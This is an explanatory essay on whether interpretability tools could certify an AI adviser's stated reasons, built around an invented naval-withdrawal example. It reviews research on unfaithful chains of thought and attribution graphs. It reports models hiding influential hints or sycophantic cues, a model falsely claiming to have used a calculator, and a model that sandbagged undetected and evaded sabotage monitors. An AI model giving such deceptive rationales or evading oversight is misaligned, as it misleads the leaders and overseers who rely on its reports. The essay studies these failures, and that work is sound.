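# Whether interpretability tools could certify an AI adviser's stated reasoning to outsiders

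## The adviser, its stated reasons and the person who must decide

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recommend a course of action and give reasons for it. A model produces those reasons as it does all its text, a word or piece of a word at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that they are what led to the recommendation. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the computation inside a model. In small, controlled cases, researchers have used its tools to find mismatches between a model's stated reasons and its computation. These results suggest a proposal in which a competent body would inspect the model with these tools and issue a certificate stating that the adviser's stated reasons are its real ones. The certificate would be for people who will never look at the evidence themselves.

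In this invented example, a defence ministry runs an AI adviser built on a language model. Two of the country's ships are patrolling a contested strait, and the minister asks whether they should stay. Officials give the adviser a long briefing file that includes fuel returns, a report of a foreign submarine and a weather forecast. The adviser recommends withdrawing the ships and gives three reasons: fuel is low, a submarine has been reported, and a storm is approaching. All three are in the file, along with a private secretary's note recording that the minister already favours withdrawal. The adviser's answer does not mention the note.

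The note may have made no difference, or it may have settled the matter, with the fuel, the submarine and the storm added afterwards as justification. The minister reads the same few sentences either way. If the note did influence the recommendation, it is an undisclosed factor, something that helped produce the advice but is missing from the stated rationale (the reasons the adviser gives in words). Human advisers have the same failing. In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, the political scientist Brooks borrows the term "indirect politicisation" for officers who anticipate what political leaders want and bend their advice to fit, against their own assessment.

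### Advice that leaders cannot fully check

Ministers depended on advice they could not fully check long before language models. Brooks's *Shaping Strategy* (2008) explains that military leaders know more about military options, from their training and daily contact with the forces, while a political leader also has every other area of policy to run and must rely on the military for information and analysis. Even high-level civilian officials may have had little exposure to military terms and basic planning assumptions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mending the Broken Dialogue*. Yet civilians make the final decision, and part of their protection is that they can argue with military advice. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, calls such advice essentially opinion, if often seasoned opinion. He recalls how Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy dismissed General Eric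 Shinseki's 2003 estimate that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and thinks they were badly wrong. Echevarria expected AI-driven analysis to make military advice more credible and therefore harder for civilians to overrule.

For comparison with the ship example, the US military already uses language models to help with staff paperwork. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Pentagon's own news service, describes GenAI.mil, a platform that opened to the department's workforce in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. The department intends its ChatGPT version for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Graham (2026) reports, citing a senior defence official, that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week. The Pentagon's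 technology chief told DefenseScoop (2026) that every combatant command now has access to AI, starting with "simpler use cases".

The use of AI for questions like the minister's is more experimental. In July 2026 the US Army tried out COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action, at a large exercise in California, according to its announcement on DVIDS, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute that were rated 97 percent viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and theirs were rated 48 percent viable. The vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and the whole test was a two-week sprint. Canter (2026), who has done staff work in the White House, the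 Pentagon and the intelligence community, takes a less enthusiastic view in *Automating the Action Officer*, writing that the typical Pentagon staff officer performs essentially the same duties as in 1956.

Smaller but more directly relevant evidence on certificates comes from a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College, described by Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) in *AI Command and Staff*. Early on, one team asked an AI system for a plan. The plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, yet one member still deferred to the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The system ran GPT-4o, now an old model, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but a better model would not obviously prevent such deference. War on the Rocks expects the problem to grow as models improve, because coherent, persuasive output can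 hide weak assumptions.

In all these cases the model works for staff, but in the ship example its advice also reaches a minister. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026), who study how states decide to use force, think models' advice will soon reach that level. They expect humans to still make the final decision where the system only recommends.

### What happens inside the model

Software first cuts the briefing file and the minister's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses them to compute a result and adds it to them, so a list at any point is the starting list plus everything the earlier layers have added. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. After the words "My advice on the two ships is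 to", the token "withdraw" might get 80 percent and "keep" 15. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, sum this up as a complicated function from input text to a probability distribution over continuations.

Based on their reading of the interpretability research, they also compare a language model to a jury that sits in relays, with a fresh panel each morning. Each panel reads some of the notes on a common table and leaves more. Nobody presides, some jurors are sharper than others, and if one group were absent, another would do its share. If they are right, the minister cannot assume that there is a single reason for "withdraw" to be found.

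A model's activations are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them, but people can't interpret them just by looking at them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across many numbers at once. A pattern that they can associate with a concept is called a feature. One feature might represent storms, and another might represent what the person asking would like to hear. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the concept and that turning the feature up or down change the model's behaviour accordingly. They caution that a feature may be only one of several forms in which the model represents the same concept.

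A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. For the ship case, a certifier could prepare several hundred briefing files, half of them with a note on the minister's wishes, and train a probe to tell the two sorts apart. Success would show that the activations carry the information, but not that the recommendation depended on it. To test that, the certifier needs an intervention, which means suppressing the feature for the minister's preference, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the recommendation changes from "withdraw" to "keep". Researchers also draw attribution graphs, which show which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

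### Reasons before, in and after the answer

Many current models write a chain of thought, a working text that comes before the answer. Every token feeds into the computation of later ones, so this text can help cause the recommendation, though the model may also reach it in ways the text leaves out. Suppose the chain of thought covers fuel and weather, then mentions that the minister wants the ships home. Anyone with access to it could spot the undisclosed factor by reading. The case is harder when the chain of thought doesn't mention the note either.

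The rationale in the final answer is a separate text, written for the minister. In "Withdraw the ships, because fuel is low", the words about fuel come after "withdraw", so they cannot have caused that word and can at best describe what did.

An after-the-fact explanation comes later still, when the minister's office asks the next morning why the adviser recommended moving the ships out. The model generates a new reply with the earlier exchange as its input. That reply may describe the earlier computation correctly, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it does, and a false but plausible explanation would read just as well.

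The certificate concerns the rationale in the final answer, because that is what the minister reads and acts on. The rationale's faithfulness is the degree to which it names the factors that caused the recommendation.

### Who can see what

The adviser is the model. Its input is the text of the file, its instructions and whatever it has written so far. It receives no readable record of its own activations, so asking it for its real reasons produces another explanation whose accuracy is also uncertain.

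The developer, the company that built the model, holds the weights, the numbers fixed by training that the model uses in every computation. It can record activations and can normally read the whole chain of thought, even where users get only a summary. But it may have no right to see the briefing file, which would be secret in a case like this. The ministry has the file but can't inspect the model's weights or activations unless it uses a model whose weights are public.

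The certifier, the person or body that inspects the model and issues the certificate, needs both the weights and the file, and depends on the developer and the ministry to supply genuine copies. The leader gets the recommendation, the three reasons and the certificate. A minister with enough time could also read the file and find the note, but could not tell whether it mattered. A person in this position is an outsider, someone who must use the advice but can neither inspect the model nor judge the inspection.

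### Three questions about one recommendation

A certificate of faithfulness would settle only whether the adviser's stated reasons produced its recommendation to withdraw. It would not settle whether fuel is in fact low, a submarine is nearby and a storm is coming, or whether withdrawal is the right decision. These three questions are easy to confuse.

Whether the stated reasons produced the advice is a separate question from whether those reasons are true and the advice is good. Suppose the fuel, the submarine and the storm are all real, and any competent admiral would bring the ships home. The note may still have produced the advice. Or suppose the submarine report did drive the recommendation, as stated in the rationale, but the supposed submarine was a whale. The certificate would be correct, even though the ships had left unnecessarily.

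Queloz and Beckmann argue against "indifferentists", who say that nobody should care where a recommendation came from so long as the outputs are good. They give the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model's score of 95 percent on a medical test is little help, because the case is unusual and the doctor would need to know the disease already to tell which past cases resemble it. Standoffs in contested straits are rarer than puzzling patients, and a minister will not have a long record of them to consult.

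Knowing the adviser's real reasons also helps the minister judge when to reconsider. If the storm turns north and a tanker reaches the ships, advice based on fuel and weather should weaken, but advice based on the note will not. The real reasons also matter if the minister is using the adviser as a second opinion. A minister who already leans towards withdrawal has grounds for more confidence if an independent source recommends it too, but if the note produced the advice, the adviser is only repeating the minister's own view.

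Erskine and Miller would object to talk of a model's "real reasons". In their view, language models only imitate deliberation and judgement, and users who forget this will defer to them too much. They may be right, but we can still ask whether the recommendation about the ships depended on the fuel figures, the submarine report, the forecast or the note. That is a question about cause and effect, and it has an answer whether or not anything inside the model deserves to be called reasoning.

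### The argument for a certificate

The argument that a certificate could do its job has six premises.

1. The claim is definite. "The stated reasons are the ones that produced this recommendation" is precise enough to be true or false of the ship case.
2. Interpretability tools can detect a mismatch. If the note drove the recommendation, an inspection has a good chance of revealing it.
3. The tools can also establish a match. If an inspection turns up fuel, submarine and storm and nothing else, that is good evidence that there was nothing else of importance.
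4. The tools work on advice of realistic length, with a thick briefing file going in and several paragraphs coming out.
5. The certifier inspected the right model, the one that actually advised the minister, on the file it actually received, and reported the result honestly.
6. The leader can draw a sound conclusion from the result without reading the evidence.

If all six hold, the minister can take the certificate as good evidence that the fuel, the submarine and the storm produced the advice. If some fail, how much the minister can still learn depends on which ones. A certifier whose tools can detect mismatches but cannot establish a match could still usefully warn the minister about the note, but could not honestly certify that the three reasons were the real ones. Even flawless tools would not help if the developer supplied a different model for inspection, or if the minister took the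 certificate to mean that withdrawing the ships was the right decision.

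## What it means for stated reasons to be faithful

Certifying that an adviser's stated reasons are the ones that produced its recommendation requires a definition of what it means for a reason to produce a recommendation. Under the usual causal definition, a factor influenced the recommendation if changing that factor alone would have changed the recommendation or its probability. Suppose the adviser cites the ships' low fuel and gives "withdraw" a probability of 80 percent on the original briefing file, but 50 percent on a copy in which the ships have full tanks. Low fuel then contributed 30 percentage points. If the second figure is also 80 percent, the fuel made no difference on its own, however prominent it is in the rationale.

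Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing a rationale is to its reader. Fuel, the submarine and the storm sound like sensible reasons whether or not they affected the advice. A faithful reason can also be false, as with the submarine that turned out to be a whale.

Completeness, which means naming every factor that mattered, is harder to separate from faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound by ordinary standards such as logic. The paper is inconsistent about soundness. It says soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then includes it among conditions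 that are "jointly necessary". A certifier should leave soundness out, because if a bad argument led the adviser to "withdraw", the minister is better off reading that argument than a good one written afterward to justify the advice.

### Three ways for a rationale to be unfaithful

A stated reason may have had no influence on the conclusion. The adviser might have recommended withdrawal just as firmly under a clear sky, in which case the storm is padding. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a statement with its negation and treating the statement as irrelevant if the conclusion stays the same. Such padding may be common. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" chains of thought, in which a model keeps writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

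The negation test can also mislead. If low fuel and the storm are each enough to justify withdrawal, changing either one alone leaves the recommendation in place, so both wrongly appear irrelevant. Barez and colleagues describe similar redundancy in arithmetic. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall the answer and calculate it at the same time, so it still answers 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its working. A certifier would therefore have to change the adviser's reasons in every combination as well as one at a time, which takes seven tests for three reasons.

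A rationale can also leave out an influential factor, as the adviser's would if the private secretary's note had been decisive. Even if the fuel, the submarine and the storm all had real influence, citing only them would mislead the minister about why the adviser gave its advice.

In the remaining kind of failure, a rationale names the right factors but misdescribes the procedure. For example, the adviser might write that it compared the fuel left with the distance to port, when it relied on a warning phrase in the fuel returns and ignored the distance. Researchers have found a model doing something similar with a simple addition problem.

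### How hint experiments work

Most of the evidence is about omitted factors, because researchers can create them on purpose. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, they check whether the model's text mentions the professor. They discard the runs in which the answer doesn't change, since there was no influence to disclose. The secretary's note is the same kind of cue, except that nobody planted it.

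In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

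More recent figures are higher and vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted it better than model size did. The rate was 53.9 percent for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with somebody's opinion and so most resemble the secretary's note.

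Those rates are for the chain of thought, but the minister reads the final answer. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the thinking text but only 28.6 percent of the answer text. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and deliberately leave it out of their answers. A keyword count can't show that the omission is deliberate, because answers are shorter and would omit a good deal anyway. A minister who relied on the answer would usually not learn about the hint, whatever the cause.

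All these percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. Fixed text patterns gave 74.4 percent, the patterns combined with language-model judges gave 82.6 percent, and a stricter judge, which required the reasoning to rely on the hint, gave 69.7 percent. Agreement between methods was close to chance for sycophancy hints. A certifier would have to decide in advance whether "I note the minister's preference" counts as disclosing that the preference mattered.

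Hint experiments are also narrow, because the researcher knows the cue beforehand and the questions are multiple-choice. A model that reliably mentions planted hints may still omit causes that researchers didn't think to test.

The published evidence on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, concerns monitorability, which is related to faithfulness but distinct from it. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes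 got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from such adversarial tests, that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. It still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

We can't tell from this how often Astra would mention the secretary's note. But if the adviser were a model like Astra, its chain of thought would mention the note less reliably than an older model's. A chain of thought that does mention the note is useful to a monitor, but it can still misstate how the note affected the advice.

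### Omission or compression?

In the original 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues argued that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Most of their argument concerns sufficiency. A language model works along many paths at once, but a chain of thought is a single line of prose and can follow at most one of them. They worried that researchers were ignoring this. In the revised count, 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought made central claims that depend on the text being faithful.

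Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, start from the same fact about parallel computation but draw a different conclusion. They argue that any account in words must compress what the model did, so some omissions are unavoidable, and a hint test that counts every omission as unfaithfulness measures incompleteness instead. They first repeated the usual experiment on three small models and, as in earlier work, found that most of the relevant chains of thought (at least 80 percent) didn't mention the hint. Then they replaced those chains of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, which shows that the text had affected some answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

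They also propose a measure called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. They have the model answer each question 128 times and keep the n attempts in which the hint changed the answer. If c of those mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are silent about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reason that if the omission is only compression, further attempts should bring the hint out, whereas a model that is truly unfaithful should stay silent. With the professor hint, one model, Gemma-3-4b, came close to 90 percent at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50. With hints in the form of metadata or black squares beside an option, the small models barely improved. A larger reasoning model,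 Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three kinds of hint, though most with the professor.

The measure is weaker evidence for their view than it looks. If 10 of 100 attempts mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10 percent, but the formula already puts faithful@16 at 84 percent. Zaman and Srivastava reply to the charge of cherry-picking that chance mentions would make the curves rise similarly for every kind of hint, which the actual curves don't do. But chance can produce different curves when some hints are mentioned less often than others. If a model mentions metadata once in a thousand attempts, its curve stays almost flat, at under 2 percent for k = 16. The minister gets only one rationale, so faithful@1 is the relevant measure for certifying it.

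Zaman and Srivastava's other experiment matters more for the certificate. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. To measure the indirect effect, they give the model the question without the hint, together with the chain of thought it wrote when the hint was there. If the hinted answer becomes more probable, the chain of thought carries the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the hinted answer became more probable in every small model and on every set of questions, even though these chains of thought never mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that such texts are not just rationalisations after the fact, and they are probably right.

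This is bad news for the minister. In the ship case, the note could lead the adviser to dwell on the storm and pass over the reasons to stay, and this one-sided reasoning could then lead it to answer "withdraw". The storm would really have influenced the answer, but the adviser would have given it that weight because the minister wanted the ships home.

The 2026 revision brings the two sides closer. Barez and colleagues now state that a chain of thought need not put every internal computation into words, and they describe some omissions as "lossy, not false". They still require it to name all the causally important factors, and they answer Zaman and Srivastava that even if hint tests overstate unfaithfulness, any notable amount of it is dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. The two sides now disagree mainly about which factors are important enough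 to mention. The need for compression may justify leaving out how the model converted tonnes of fuel into days at sea, but it does little to justify leaving out the note, which the adviser could have disclosed in a dozen words.

### What would count as evidence from inside the model

If an explanation doesn't mention a cue, a certifier may want to know whether the cue helped produce the explanation anyway. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims that it did. The test case is after-the-fact explanation. A model answers a question after reading that a domain expert chose a certain wrong option, and is then asked in a separate prompt why it chose that option. In three small models, the expert's opinion raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in under 2 percent of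 cases in three of the four models he tested, and in 6.4 percent in the fourth.

Researchers usually offer three kinds of internal evidence that an explanation draws on the real cause, but Eftekharizadeh points out that each could have another explanation. They may find that a few components of the model account for most of the cue's effect, but those components might matter for any fluent text. They may copy activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage and see the explanation change, but activations copied from anywhere else might also change it. Or they may find a direction in the activations (a pattern across many numbers) that predicts which option the expert named, but, like a successful probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

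He proposes to fix this by pairing each result with a control that is as similar as possible but contains no information about the cue. For the direction, the control is another direction, fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that record which option the expert named. The certifier then removes or replaces each direction in the activations and compares the effects. The claim fails if editing the control direction has much the same effect as editing the real one.

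The researcher must fix the variable, the measurement, the place in the model, the controls and the pass mark before looking at the data that will decide the matter. The place may not be chosen because the intervention happens to work there. The final data get a single analysis, and a researcher who fails on them may not switch to another measurement. The main pass mark uses the ratio

R = |effect of the control direction| / |effect of the cue direction|.

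The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for R must be below 0.5, so that the control clearly accounts for less than half of the effect. The cue direction's effect must also be distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect must be at most a tenth of the effect of actually changing the cue.

Eftekharizadeh's strongest-looking result shows why he is so strict. In one model, the fitted direction recovered the expert's choice almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and had the largest effect in the study, clearly beating a random direction of similar geometry. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. None of the three main models passed the test. Another, added later, passed on one measure, but the edits to its activations were not of equal size, so the result may have another explanation. A failed test means only that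 this method did not establish a role for the cue, which may still have played one.

These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, but the same precautions apply to certification. Before examining the ship case, a certifier would have to name the contrast (a note favouring withdrawal against a note favouring staying), choose the measurement, build the scrambled control and commit to a pass mark. In the 0.95 case, a certifier who compared the result only with a random direction could have signed a certificate that the evidence did not support.

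### How a reason can match a computation

The adviser's rationale is about fuel and storms, but its computation consists of numbers. Barez and colleagues connect the two through a causal abstraction, a simple causal model that behaves like the detailed one. For the ships, the simple model might have three inputs (fuel, submarine, storm) and one output (withdraw or keep). A certifier would need to identify which activations represent "fuel is low", then replace their values in the original run with those from a run with full tanks. If the simple model predicts "keep" after this change, the adviser should recommend keeping the ships. If such predictions hold across many changes, "because fuel is low" is a correct higher-level description of the computation, just as "the brakes failed" can correctly explain a crash without mentioning atoms.

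In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as good if it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. They make no claim about the inside of the model. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it, and after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. They also tested whether three tools for reading activations helped another AI system make such predictions, and found no improvement. The tools often picked up both the relevant concept and the behaviour. But when the researchers checked the tool that describes activations in sentences, its descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the true causal claims.

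Behaviour is the natural thing to test for most of what the minister wants to know, since the fuel, submarine, storm and note are all in the file. Behaviour alone cannot establish which procedure the adviser followed, because two different procedures can give the same answers on every file anyone tries. Even when testing behaviour, the certifier has to decide what "low fuel" means. The adviser may respond to the tonnage figures or to an officer's remark that the tanks are "worryingly low", but the minister would take the rationale to mean the tonnage. A certificate should therefore state the comparison used to test each reason, for instance the actual fuel figures against figures for full tanks, with the officer's remark unchanged.

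### Two sentences a certifier might sign

The weak certificate for the ship case would read: "Low fuel, the reported submarine and the approaching storm each influenced the recommendation to withdraw." This rules out listing reasons that had no influence. It is definite enough to be true or false if it specifies a comparison for each reason and a minimum effect, such as ten percentage points on the probability of "withdraw". But it would still be true if the note had decided the recommendation.

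The strong certificate would read: "No undisclosed factor was decisive for the recommendation to withdraw." A factor is decisive if, without it, the adviser would have recommended keeping the ships. This covers the note, but the certifier must also decide what else counts as a factor. In one case collected by Karvonen and colleagues, a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. They traced this to the model's general habit of plotting sine waves in MATLAB, rather than to anything the user had written. A naval adviser could have a similar habit of recommending withdrawal whenever a file mentions a submarine. A strong certificate that covers only the contents of the file would miss such habits, but to cover them the certifier would have to rule out causes that are not written down anywhere.

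Neither sentence implies the other. The strong one could be true even if the mention of the storm was padding, and the minister couldn't learn from either sentence whether the adviser had described its procedure correctly.

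## How an attribution graph is made, and the stated reasons it has contradicted

Finding out which procedure an adviser followed requires looking inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have published a method for tracing part of that procedure, one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The results include several cases in which the model's written account of its reasoning did not match the computation behind its answer.

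### A readable copy of the model

Each layer of a language model has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an adviser about to write "withdraw" can use fuel returns from forty pages earlier. The MLP processes the information at each token separately. Because the MLPs' raw numbers are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at any time.

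At each layer k, the transcoder takes the model's current list of numbers, x(k), and computes how active each feature is:

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k)).

E(k) is a table of learned weights that fixes which pattern in x(k) each feature responds to. JumpReLU turns every result below a threshold into zero, which keeps weakly matching features off. The transcoder then uses the active features to imitate the output of the MLP at layer n:

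ŷ(n) = D(1→n) a(1) + D(2→n) a(2) + … + D(n→n) a(n).

Each D is another table of learned weights that converts the activity of one layer's features into a contribution to layer n. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because a feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one. Training adjusts E and D to bring ŷ(n) close to the MLP's real output, and penalises feature activity so that few features are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

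Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces the replacement model. When run on its own, it only roughly reproduces the original model, because errors in one layer feed into the next. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, after researchers had excluded the easy ones.

That is too rough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy for one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation, and add that gap back as a fixed correction. They also freeze attention by fixing how much each token draws on each earlier one at the amounts the original model computed. They fix the scaling factors that keep the model's numbers in range in the same way.

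The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it. Matching outputs also don't guarantee that the copy and the original use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a mathematical approximation that matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

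### From features to a graph

The nodes of the attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the candidate next tokens. An edge shows how much one node contributed directly to another. For a source feature s and a target feature t, its strength is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t).

Here a(s) is how active the source feature is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks the weight into three factors, for the simpler kind of transcoder whose features write to one layer only:

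w(s→t) = d(s)ᵀ J e(t).

The list d(s) is what the source feature writes into the model, and e(t) is the pattern the target responds to. The Jacobian, J, is a table describing how the model carries numbers from the source's layer and token to the target's when its attention and other nonlinear parts are frozen. The ᵀ means that d(s) is laid out as a row, so the product is a single number. For a cross-layer transcoder, the weight is the sum of these products over all the layers the source writes to before the target.

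Because the frozen parts are constants, the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose the naval adviser has a feature for "reasons to leave" that becomes active when its input passes 5. On the minister's file, it receives 3 from a storm feature (activity 6, weight 0.5), 1 from a fuel feature and 4 from a feature for the minister's preference, for a total of 8. Without the preference, the total would be 4 and the "reasons to leave" feature would stay off.

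Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix M. Influence along paths of every length is then

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where M² covers paths of two edges, M³ paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. They drop the nodes with the least influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten at the cost of about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and people label these and sort them into groups by hand.

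The graph describes the copy, so a path in it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original and observe the effects. They usually set the features to the negative of their normal values, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. The editing method nearly guarantees the expected change in the next features along the path, so the informative results are the changes further along and in the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues regard the change in the answer as the most important check.

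### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers "36+59" with 95. In the graph, one group of paths estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a feature for sums near 92. Another path determines the last digit. Features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

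When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Adding 9 to itself would give that final 8. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have been 92, and the researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the size estimate but not the last-digit path.

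Lindsey and colleagues also found the addition-table feature active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998. Since the feature does the same job in a citation as in an arithmetic problem, it is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt.

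The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its explanation was the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. Part of this is close to the truth, since the model does look up 6 plus 9. But carrying the 1 would make the tens digit depend on the ones column, and suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation and found that the model had used the same features.

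Arithmetic features are unusually easy to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, whereas no one can plot a "reasons to leave" feature over every possible briefing file. Before making these plots, Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled several features, for instance mistaking the addition-table entry for "the sum ends in 5". Automatic labelling did much worse in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups of features got a name that described an arithmetic mechanism.

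### Why the skill and the explanation come apart

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and people who write about adding 36 and 59 describe carrying the 1. It learns to add because training adjusts its weights to make correct next tokens more probable, which strengthens any internal method that yields 95, including one nobody has written down. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method. This account is plausible but is not an experimental result. It fits the ship case well, because an adviser that learned to justify itself from staff papers would have been trained on a lot of text about fuel and weather, and very little that admits to recommending something because the minister would like it.

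Training can sometimes narrow the gap between a model's stated reasons and its computation. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make choices for fictitious characters according to hidden preferences. With enough of this training, models could start to report those preferences accurately, without any training in reporting. The computations behind the choice and the report had significantly more in common in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models can describe their internal states accurately but do so inconsistently. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models directly on explanations of their own internals and examines whether a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. So "carried the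 1" shows the minister that a correct answer and a fluent, sensible explanation can come from different computations, but not that every explanation is invented.

### Three chains of thought about mathematics

In the addition example, Haiku explained its method after it had answered. Lindsey and colleagues also examined three chains of thought, which Haiku wrote before it answered.

In one example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph shows that it worked out the square root of 64, as stated in its text.

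In another, Haiku needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator and gave a number. It had no calculator, and the graph contains no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that the speaker doesn't care whether the statement is true. They add that the model may have done some computing that their method misses, for example by using the fact that cosines of random numbers tend to be close to 1 or −1. The claim about the calculator is false either way, and we know this without the graph because the researchers gave the model no calculator.

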